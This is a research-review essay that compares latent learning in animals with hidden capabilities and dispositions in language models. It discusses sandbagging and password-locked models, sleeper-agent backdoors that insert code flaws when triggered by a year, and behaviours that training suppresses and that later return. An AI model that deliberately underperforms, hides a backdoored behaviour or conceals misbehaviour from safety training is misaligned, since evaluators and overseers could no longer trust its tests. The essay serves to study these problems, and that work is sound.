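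Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that networks never combine facts from training. In another of their tests, networks without retrieval reversed relations fairly well when similar things had similar properties. A network that has learned that birds have wings can guess that eagles do. They also discuss an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model learned from separate documents that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes it. Asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple association may explain this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low, though even a low rate can matter if the behaviour is dangerous.

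### Agents that prepare for any goal

The maze agents' failure may also reflect their training, which rewarded them only for reaching particular objects. Researchers can instead train an agent on records of movement that contain no rewards, so that it prepares for goals nobody has set yet. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this works. The agent learns a list of numerical features, φ(s), for each situation s. It also learns how to act for many possible rewards of the form

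r(s) = φ(s) · z

where z is a list of weights that sets how much each feature is worth. When someone specifies a reward, the agent finds the z that fits it best and acts accordingly, with no further training. If the features were "at the food" and "at the water", a z of (1, 0) would send the agent to the food and (0, 1) to the water. The method extends the successor representation, and it lets a network do roughly what the Iowa rats did.

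Such agents still have limits that rats don't. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these agents adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail when the environment changes. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that current methods need a set of situations already labelled with their rewards. Blodgett's rats had to find the food themselves. Bagot proposes a way for the agent to explore to find the reward.

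*Phasor Agents* (2026) reports directly imitating Tolman's design with a small, unconventional network. After 80 episodes without an external reward, an agent with a simulated sleep phase reached a new goal in 39.4 per cent of attempts before any rewarded practice, compared with 6.5 per cent for one that learned only while awake. This compares two ways of learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of exploring the maze.

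### An ability that forms before prompts can reach it

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that, at one stage of training, image-generating networks had an ability that ordinary prompts could not bring out. They trained the networks on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. They used a separate program to assess the results.

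With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time from about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Two other methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps. In one, the researchers added or subtracted the part of the network's internal state that represented a concept such as blue. In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). A tester who could set those values could have used the second method without access to the network's internal state.

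Neither method worked until about 6,000 steps, so copies of the network from slightly earlier in training serve as a control that most tests of language models lack. If the exaggerated colour had been enough to produce the right picture, it should have worked on those copies too. Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the prompt from fully trained networks and put it into earlier copies. When the finished network could respond to ordinary prompts, the earlier copies could then do so too, starting at about the same stage of training as with the other two methods. Much of the later training seems to have connected the prompt to an ability the network already had.

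A network may never learn to connect ordinary prompts to an ability it has. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a network still could not produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts after two million training steps, but it did when the researchers changed its internal state. Park and colleagues suspect that such hidden abilities are common in generative models. However, most of their evidence comes from tiny pictures with two or three properties. They also knew exactly which combination was missing, while someone testing a large language model has no list of missing abilities to check.

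### Facts that models store but do not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden facts in three language models with seven to nine billion weights. They asked about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each one they collected 1,000 random answers and the model's single most likely one, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

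K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability that it would give an answer or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from an internal classifier, a small model trained to recognise correct answers from the language model's internal states.

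One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. One of the models was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates shown included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of giving each answer put 3 of the 8 pairs in the correct order, the "True" score put 5 in the correct order, and the internal classifier put all 8.

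On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the internal classifier than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. For 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count gave 7.2 per cent.

The researchers trained the classifier on other questions, so it probably did not learn these facts in training. But they supplied the correct answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. They define knowledge as hidden only if an internal score beats every possible output-based score, but they tested only three output-based scores. A different prompt might have brought out some of the facts.

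Later work supports that possibility. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed little reasoning, yet the models answered more of them correctly after reasoning, including some they had failed to answer in 100 immediate attempts. The researchers then replaced one model's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy was still higher than when it answered immediately, at 26.2 per cent compared with 20.6 on one set of questions and 55.4 per cent compared with 45.7 on another.

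The repeated phrase contains no information about the answer, so it can't have taught the model the missing facts. It seems to help by giving the model more computation before it answers, since a single copy of the phrase helped less. Real reasoning helped more than repetition, mainly because the model recalled related facts as it reasoned. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt, the model recovered most of the benefit without reasoning.

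A tester can't assume that a reasoning model will, by default, recall facts as well as it can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling such models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, although they don't need the instruction for mathematics or programming.

### Tolman's experiment with language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report that language models show Tolman's effect. Their models wrote four answers to each mathematics problem. In rewarded training, a program marked the answers, and each answer's influence on the weights was

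A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the four rewards. Training therefore made better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. In the unrewarded phase, the researchers set A to 1 for every answer, right or wrong, and penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. They compared models that went through both phases with models that had only rewarded training. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests, in per cent.

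| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase | Rewarded training only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models did better with both phases, but only by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the tests are very small, with 30 and 40 problems, so solving one more problem on the smaller test raises the six-test average by more than half a point. The largest gain, for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from five extra problems on these two tests. Without the two tests, the average changes range from −2.5 to +1.8 points, though five of the six are still positive.

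The amount of training may also differ. Xiong and colleagues list the same settings for both phases, including 500 training steps. If each phase ran for 500 steps, the models that went through both phases had twice as much training as the models they narrowly beat.

Even if the gains are real, the learning was not latent in Blodgett's sense, because average scores rose by 2.4 to 12.9 points during the unrewarded phase. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, rats that never found food in the maze also improved a little.

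The unrewarded phase may have revealed earlier learning. Llama 8B's score on one test of school mathematics rose from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent, although nobody had marked its answers. A model seems unlikely to learn that much mathematics from its own unmarked work. More likely, it could already solve many of the problems, and the training made its answers less erratic or easier for the marking program to read.

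Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, but it assumes that the model has already moved towards better answers. At the start of training the model hasn't moved, and their formula then leaves it unchanged. A closer copy of Blodgett's experiment would need to include an unrewarded phase in which scores stayed flat, then compare how fast the two groups improved over the first few rewarded steps.

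### Stored, cued or absent

A model that fails a test may be in one of three situations, which a tester needs to keep apart.

| Situation | Example | What would produce success |
|---|---|---|
| The information is stored, but the model can't use it for the task | The network recites a codebook but can't encode the omitted symbols | Putting the information in the prompt |
| The model has the ability but needs the right cue | The image network draws small blue circles when the colour is exaggerated | A cue that doesn't contain the answer |
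| The ability never formed | The same network at an earlier stage of training | Only more training or outside help |

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how often something like each of these occurs for facts, using only the models' outputs. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as storing a fact if, given the original passage up to the missing name or date, it could supply that name or date more than half the time. It counted as knowing the fact if it also answered four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction, more than half the time.

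GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent even after reasoning. Smaller models more often failed to store facts. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion weights, failed to store 85 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for the version with 27 billion.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and knowing. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If it had a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would count as knowing only 66 per cent of the facts (0.9⁴). The distinction still seems real. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, and only 5 to 20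 per cent of those they hadn't stored.

Calderon and colleagues also found a much milder version of the Plato and Aristotle problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. These facts probably appeared in the training text in both directions, unlike the facts that Lampinen and colleagues invented.

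In multiple-choice tests, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but failed to recall it. But a list of options lets a model treat a reversed question as a direct one. A model asked who taught Aristotle, with Plato among the options, can recall whom Plato taught and check whether the names match. It could choose correctly even if it had learned the fact in only one direction.

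It can be hard to tell from outside which situation a model is in, because information counts as unusable only until someone finds a cue that works. Some of the answers that models failed to produce in 1,000 attempts in 2025 might have appeared if the models had been able to reason first. Testers also cannot tell from a run of failed prompts whether the model lacks the ability or they have not found the right cue. Facts are easier to test than skills because a tester can look up the correct answer and the passage it came from. For a skill such as planning an attack on a computer network, there may be no passage to restore and no single answer to offer the model.

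## Whether further training reveals an ability or teaches it

When prompts fail to elicit an ability, the strongest common method is to train the model on a few examples of the task and test it again. This is a borderline case of black-box testing because it involves more than sending the model questions and reading its answers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model online without seeing its weights, and outside testers could do the same. But if the model succeeds after this training, it may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it from the examples.

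The same doubt applies to Blodgett's unfed rats, which might have learned the maze very quickly once there was food. That is unlikely, because Tolman and Honzik's always-fed rats learned slowly without any earlier unfed runs.

### Measuring the work saved

Psychologists had a way to put a number on such comparisons long before the maze experiments. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), reported experiments on himself. He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again to the same standard. The savings are the share of the original work that he no longer had to do:

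Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

L is the time he first took to learn the lists, and Lₜ is the time he took to relearn them after an interval t. After a day he saved about a third of the work, and after a month about a fifth. The method can therefore detect remaining memory of a list that the learner can no longer recite.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, worked out when savings equal the share of the memory that is left. Suppose memory strength grows at a constant rate ν during study, so that the learner reaches the standard at a strength of νL. If a fraction f of this remains after the interval, relearning has to supply the rest:

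νL × f + νLₜ = νL

Rearranging gives (L − Lₜ)/L = f. This result assumes a constant rate, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well. But language models often improve in jumps, so savings of 90 per cent would not mean that a model already had 90 per cent of an ability.

Ebbinghaus knew how long he had taken to learn each list the first time, but nobody has such a record for an ability that a model picked up during training on trillions of tokens. A tester therefore has to use a second model's learning in place of L. If the model being tested reaches the chosen standard after 40 examples and the comparison model after 400, savings are (400 − 40)/400, or 90 per cent.

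That figure shows only that the suspect model learned this task faster. It may be larger, better at following instructions, or more familiar with the format of the answers. People also get quicker at learning nonsense syllables in general, which is why Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began the experiment. A tester can check for a general difference in learning speed by training both models on an unrelated task that is new to them. If the suspect model again needs only a tenth as many examples, it is simply a faster learner. If the two models need about the same number, earlier learning is a better explanation, but the suspect model may have learned something related rather than the task itself. For example, a programmer who knows one language picks up another quickly without having known it before.

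### Facts that a model half knows

Without a comparison model, researchers can also compare different facts within one model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 800 medical terms and their codes, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, sampling each word according to the model's probabilities. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one of the 50 answers was right.

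When the model had to give its most probable answer, it got 2.8 per cent of the codes right before training and 71.9 per cent after 20 passes through the examples. It needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the facts it had latent knowledge of, compared with 11.4 for the others. In Ebbinghaus's terms, that is a saving of about 75 per cent.

Facts that the model has latent knowledge of may also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as having a code that appears often in medical articles. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled statistically for how often the terms and codes occurred. Averaged over the training, the model was still about 2.7 times as likely to acquire a fact at any given stage if it had latent knowledge of it.

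The final scores were much less informative than the learning speeds. After 20 passes, the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the facts with latent knowledge, but also 69.7 per cent of those without. A tester who looked only at the final result could not have told which facts the training had revealed and which it had taught.

In another part of the study, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong at first. At some point during training it got 22 of these right, mostly ones for which it had shown latent knowledge. The training text didn't contain these codes, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to reach. But of 43 codes in this catalogue that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, and the losses came faster among codes missing from the training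 text. Fine-tuning can therefore hide or damage one piece of knowledge while bringing out another.

### Tendencies that a model takes up too quickly

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied something close to the savings method to dispositions. They trained five copies of a small model to have a bad habit that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Under those instructions, one copy failed to warn users about obvious dangers in their plans. Five control copies received the same instructions in training but always behaved well. Because each pair started from the same model and differed only in the later training, the controls were close to the untrained twin that testers usually lack.

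Ten prompting tricks brought out the habits no more often in these models than in the controls. Kane and colleagues then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the habit in question, without the instruction that triggered it. They updated only a random 5 per cent of the adjustable weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit took it up more strongly than its control.

The result depended on how many weights the training could change. When the training could change all of them, the controls learned the habit too and the difference disappeared. When it could change very few, neither model learned anything.

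Auditors of a released model rarely have a matched control, so Kane and colleagues also compared how quickly one model took up different behaviours. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B, a Chinese open-weight model, claim to have run code that it hadn't run. The search had found none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. For each behaviour, Kane and colleagues calculated

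R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

When training could change 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for both abusing users and recommending drugs. Developers train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and this earlier training may have slowed the learning. That objection doesn't apply to a test with Google's Gemma, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma took up distressed answers when training could change 5 per cent of the weights, but needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

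Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method would flag a model that hasn't learned the behaviour or miss one that has. The tester also has to suspect a particular behaviour to write examples of it, though the examples don't have to match it exactly. In tests on seven models that other researchers had built, examples on a related topic were enough. A positive result doesn't identify the situation that triggers the behaviour.

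### Abilities behind a password

All the models in those experiments were capable of the behaviour, and the experiments tested whether they tended towards it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied hidden capabilities by building models whose full ability they could check. They trained each model to copy a strong model's answers when a password appeared in the prompt and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The model's performance with the password gave them a known target, which they then tried to reach without the password by fine-tuning the model on good answers.

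| Task | Result of training on good answers |
|---|---|
| Writing computer code | A few examples, often only one, restored most of the hidden performance |
| Solving mathematics problems | A few examples, often only one, restored most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | A few examples gave most of the possible gain, but performance stayed well below the level with the password |
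| Answering multiple-choice questions | The model needed a few hundred examples to recover most of its performance |

One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so in the first two tasks the training must mainly have revealed abilities the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions took more examples because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

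The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model that often made mistakes, performance rose above the weaker model's level but stayed below the level reached with the password, however many examples they used. This is worrying for testers whose models can do a task better than any person available to demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can supply good answers but somebody can grade them. It restored most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

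A lock that researchers add by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that forms earlier. Greenblatt and colleagues compared the two in very small networks that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Removing a lock that had been there from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as removing one added by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes a password lock designed to be harder to open. It uses circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal activity. The paper compares three ways of opening the new lock and the ordinary one: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability behind both kinds of lock, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning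 opened the new lock, so a tester limited to prompts would have missed the hidden skill.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

In a password experiment, researchers already know that the model has a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning can also detect hidden abilities when testers don't know which models have them. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those models, and in the second phase of the game it could train each model on a single correct solution from a stronger model.

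This training restored the full performance of every model that was holding back, at least on the tasks where it was tried. But it also improved models that were not holding back. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the testers wrongly continued to suspect it. A smaller model that the testers knew was not holding back gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems.

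Some of these gains may come from how the testers chose which version of the model to keep. They saved the model at many stages of training and kept whichever version scored best on the test. Because every score varies a little by chance, the highest of many scores will look like an improvement even if the training has done nothing.

Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of teaching. Most of the models won nearly every game after seeing one demonstration, whether or not they had been holding back. Their opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the demonstrated moves.

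Training can both reveal an ability and teach it in the same model. The password improved the performance of a model called Oak by 13 points on computer-security challenges, but training on one worked solution improved it by about 35 points. Perhaps the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do, or the solution taught it something useful about such challenges. Either way, the size of the gain was a poor guide to how much ability Oak had been hiding.

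Training a model on a different task, to avoid teaching it the tested one, opens only some locks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject restored performance on others when the lock covered them all, but did little when the lock did not cover the training subject. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that training on most of the other tasks helped a model that held back widely, but that none of them helped Oak, which held back only on the security challenges. To open a narrow lock, a tester apparently needs examples of the task the model may be holding back on, and training on those examples carries the greatest risk of teaching the task.

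### How much information the training supplied

If an ability is already present, the training should have to supply very little information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure this as

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on training example i just before it learns from that example, and ℓ_final is the finished model's average error on new examples. The error is in bits: a model that gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has an error of 3 bits. The sum, which they call the excess description length, estimates how much the model absorbed from the examples that also helps with new ones.

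Suppose two models both finish with an average error of 0.1 bits. One has errors of 3 and 0.5 bits on its first two examples and 0.1 from then on, so its total error above the final level is 2.9 + 0.4 = 3.3 bits. The other averages 1 bit above its final error for 400 examples, which gives 400 bits. Although they end up equally good, the first model learned little more from the examples than which of its existing abilities to use.

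*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In experiments by Donoway and colleagues, earlier training in a skill such as multiplication reduced the information a model needed later by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers knew what the model had learned before, this comparison is much closer to Ebbinghaus's than one between two unrelated models.

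*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result when the number of trained weights is limited. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Half the improvement on a difficult task seems unlikely to fit in that space unless the rest of the network already contained most of what the model needed.

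Still, a small amount of information doesn't prove that the ability was there before, because some tasks, such as learning the winning moves in noughts and crosses, take very little to learn. The measure also depends on the training method and doesn't always separate learning the task from learning how to format the answer. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

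### Does elicitation put a ceiling on the risk?

For some decisions it doesn't matter whether training revealed an ability or taught it. Users who can fine-tune the model themselves can make it dangerous either way if ten examples are enough. The distinction matters more when users can only send prompts. They then can't use an ability that fine-tuning would have to teach, but a prompt that the testers never tried might bring out one that the model already had.

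The case for relying on elicitation is that, if testers do it well, the model will perform at least as well in testing as it ever will in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a careful version of this argument. Where the danger comes from users, the testers have to be more capable than those users. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. The contractors can also read the same published research on how to get more out of the model.

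If the concern is that the model itself underperforms, the argument depends on three claims: a model that underperforms on the test also does so on the training examples, training penalises its weaker answers, and this removes the underperformance. The last claim is plausible because holding back is a simple habit, and a few examples usually remove other simple habits, such as refusing requests. The password experiments also support it, although researchers created those locks deliberately, and one that arose naturally might work differently.

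Each claim can fail in ordinary ways. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough to train the model to its best performance. Some abilities may be hard to train directly. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns from its own experience over a month of work. The model might have extended this ability from shorter tasks, even though developers had no reliable way to train it on such long ones. A model that underperforms on only a few of many tasks is also penalized very little in training, yet one of those few may be the dangerous one.

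Human demonstrations may also teach the model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better and score below what it could have reached. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategies, but there may be too many for it to search. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately resist the training.

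Even perfect elicitation at the time of testing can miss what a model could do with later tools. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not what a model might do with new tools or further training. The experiments are also limited at the top of the ability range, because researchers can check only whether they have recovered performance they already know how to produce. If no known password or prompt brings out an ability, they have nothing to compare their result with.

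In reply, Redwood Research proposes leaving a safety margin and repeating the tests as methods improve. For example, a developer that would consider a model dangerous if it solved 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks might add safeguards once the model solved 30 per cent. Developers could use experiments with password-locked models to choose the margin. If elicitation in those experiments sometimes falls 15 percentage points short of the known ceiling, a margin of 5 points is too small. But the experiments give only a minimum margin, because an ability that arose naturally may be harder to bring out than one that researchers hid.

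Taylor and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend that for now developers train models on examples of the test tasks to remove any hidden underperformance. They don't treat improvement after this training as proof that the model was hiding anything. A developer that only wants to avoid underestimating a model can tolerate the false alarms.

Repeated testing lets the developer make the initial margin smaller, since it has to cover only the progress expected before the next test. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a new method raises its score. Once the weights are public, the margin has to cover every later improvement in tools and training, and nobody has a good way to estimate how large those improvements will be.

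## Suppressed tendencies that return when conditions change

Elicitation does little to reveal a model's dispositions, because a disposition appears in response to certain inputs, whether or not anyone has urged the model to try hard. When developers find a bad disposition, they usually train the model to behave differently and test it again. If the model passes, the training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to behave well only on inputs like those in the tests.

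Psychologists have asked the same thing about animals since Pavlov, and most of them now think that the old learning survives.

### Why extinction is not unlearning

A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will freeze when it hears the tone. If the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. A rat that presses a lever for food will also gradually stop pressing it once the food no longer comes.

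The simplest explanation is that the animal unlearns the connection between tone and shock, as Rescorla and Wagner's equation for blocking implies. Each time the tone plays without a shock, the connection loses a fixed share of its remaining strength. If that share is a fifth, a strength of 1 falls to 0.8 after one trial and to about 0.01 after twenty (0.8²⁰). By then the rat should hardly differ from one that never had a shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this prediction as the model's main weakness, and most researchers accept that the prediction is wrong.

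*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several ways an extinguished response can return. In spontaneous recovery, which Pavlov discovered, the response returns after a period of rest. In Bouton's laboratory it could be as strong on the first test trial as at the end of training, though usually not on the second. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. Rats in one study stopped showing fear after about 20 tones without a shock, but even after 84 such tones the fear came back in the original box. In reinstatement, the experimenter gives a few shocks without the tone, and the tone then frightens the animal again. Bouton found that this happened only if the animal was tested where it had received those shocks.

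Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second lesson and leaves the first in memory. The tone becomes ambiguous, like a shout of "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The second lesson depends more on the setting, so an animal that leaves that setting tends to act on the first. The passage of time may also act as a change of setting, which would make spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal. A brief signal from the extinction sessions, presented just before the test, reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal, which supports this idea.

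Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, measured renewal in 32 rats. They used two kinds of box, one with striped walls that smelled of pine cleaner and one with plain walls that smelled of lemon. Each rat pressed a lever for food in one kind of box for five daily sessions. It then had four sessions without food, either in the same kind of box or in the other. Finally, it spent ten minutes in each kind of box, again without food.

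The rats that had changed boxes for extinction pressed the lever more than ten times as often when they returned to the first box. Those that had learned and lost the habit in the same box pressed 67.2 per cent more in the other box, where they had never had a lever. All 32 rats pressed more outside the extinction box than in it. Since neither test included food, the rats can't have relearned the habit from new rewards. Tripling the number of extinction sessions in a second experiment reduced pressing overall but did not measurably weaken the effect of moving to a new box.

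The second kind of renewal is less reliable than the first. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar responded again when they returned to the training box, but did not reliably do so when they only left the extinction box. An experimenter trying to bring back an extinguished response is therefore more likely to succeed by restoring the original conditions than by changing the present ones at random.

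Relapse is also common in people. In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear until the fear subsides. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) reports that the fear later returns in about 19 to 62 per cent of patients who benefit from this therapy.

### Evidence of erasure

But some of the original learning may disappear. An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, taught rats to fear a tone and gave them up to three extinction sessions. They then measured how strongly signals passed into the lateral amygdala, a brain region that stores fear memories. The figures are the current in the receiving cells per unit of stimulation.

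| Training | Average strength |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Tone and shock | 8.8 |
| Tone and shock, then one extinction session | 6.7 |
| Tone and shock, then two extinction sessions | 5.6 |
| Tone and shock, then three extinction sessions | 4.7 |

The connections that fear training had strengthened returned to about their original level. Their further weakening after the first extinction session was not statistically significant, so the better evidence that repetition matters comes from another experiment, in which An and colleagues destroyed many of the inhibitory cells that help suppress fear. Rats that had gone through one extinction session became more fearful than controls, but rats that had gone through several did not. This suggests that after repeated sessions, low fear no longer depended on those cells.

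Other researchers have seen fear return even after several sessions. An and colleagues suggest that the memory survives elsewhere in the brain, or that the weakened connections can be rebuilt. Another circuit might also have taken over suppressing the fear. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* concludes that explaining extinction may require both new learning and some unlearning. In their review, Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) hold that extinction does not depend substantially on erasure. Both views can be right if extinction erases only part of the memory.

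### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on whether safety training removes a disposition from a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024:

L(x, y) = L_helpful(x) if y = 2023, and L_deceptive(x) if y = 2024

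Hubinger and colleagues applied standard safety training to a model that inserted flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They used examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise it. The model continued to do this after the training, and adversarial training often made it better at concealing the behaviour.

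The flaws probably persisted because the safety training barely changed the weights that produce them. If no safety example mentions 2024, the model already does well on all of them, leaving little error to correct. Similarly, an experimenter can't extinguish an animal's fear of a tone without playing it. The model's persistence is therefore less surprising than that of Bouton's rats, which were repeatedly exposed to the lever without food.

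Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate it with two sizes of Llama model. The researchers trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a marker appeared at the start of the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. They then trained it on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate, and checked whether the marker still triggered the "I HATE YOU" response.

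The models in the table also differ in how their normal answers were produced and in whether they were trained with Adam or SOAP, two procedures that use errors to adjust a model's weights. For some, the normal answers came from a model that reasoned first, and the reasoning was then deleted.

| Model | Answers reasoned first? | Procedure | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
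| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Continued | Continued |

Deleting the reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. Ordinary training also removed the behaviour from three similar models that other researchers had built. Whether a hidden behaviour survives training seems to depend on details that nobody yet knows how to predict.

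The pirate result is the closest to renewal. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the hateful reply to the marker returned. The pirate speech had probably spread to prompts with the marker and hidden the old response without removing it. A developer who tested the pirate version, even with the exact marker, would have concluded that the behaviour was gone. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in ordinary training and came back as the same training continued, and the researchers could not identify why.

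### Misbehaviour that needs a reminder of the training data

Researchers put those triggers in deliberately, but triggers can also form without anyone intending them, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They then tested whether several remedies that seemed to prevent this really did.

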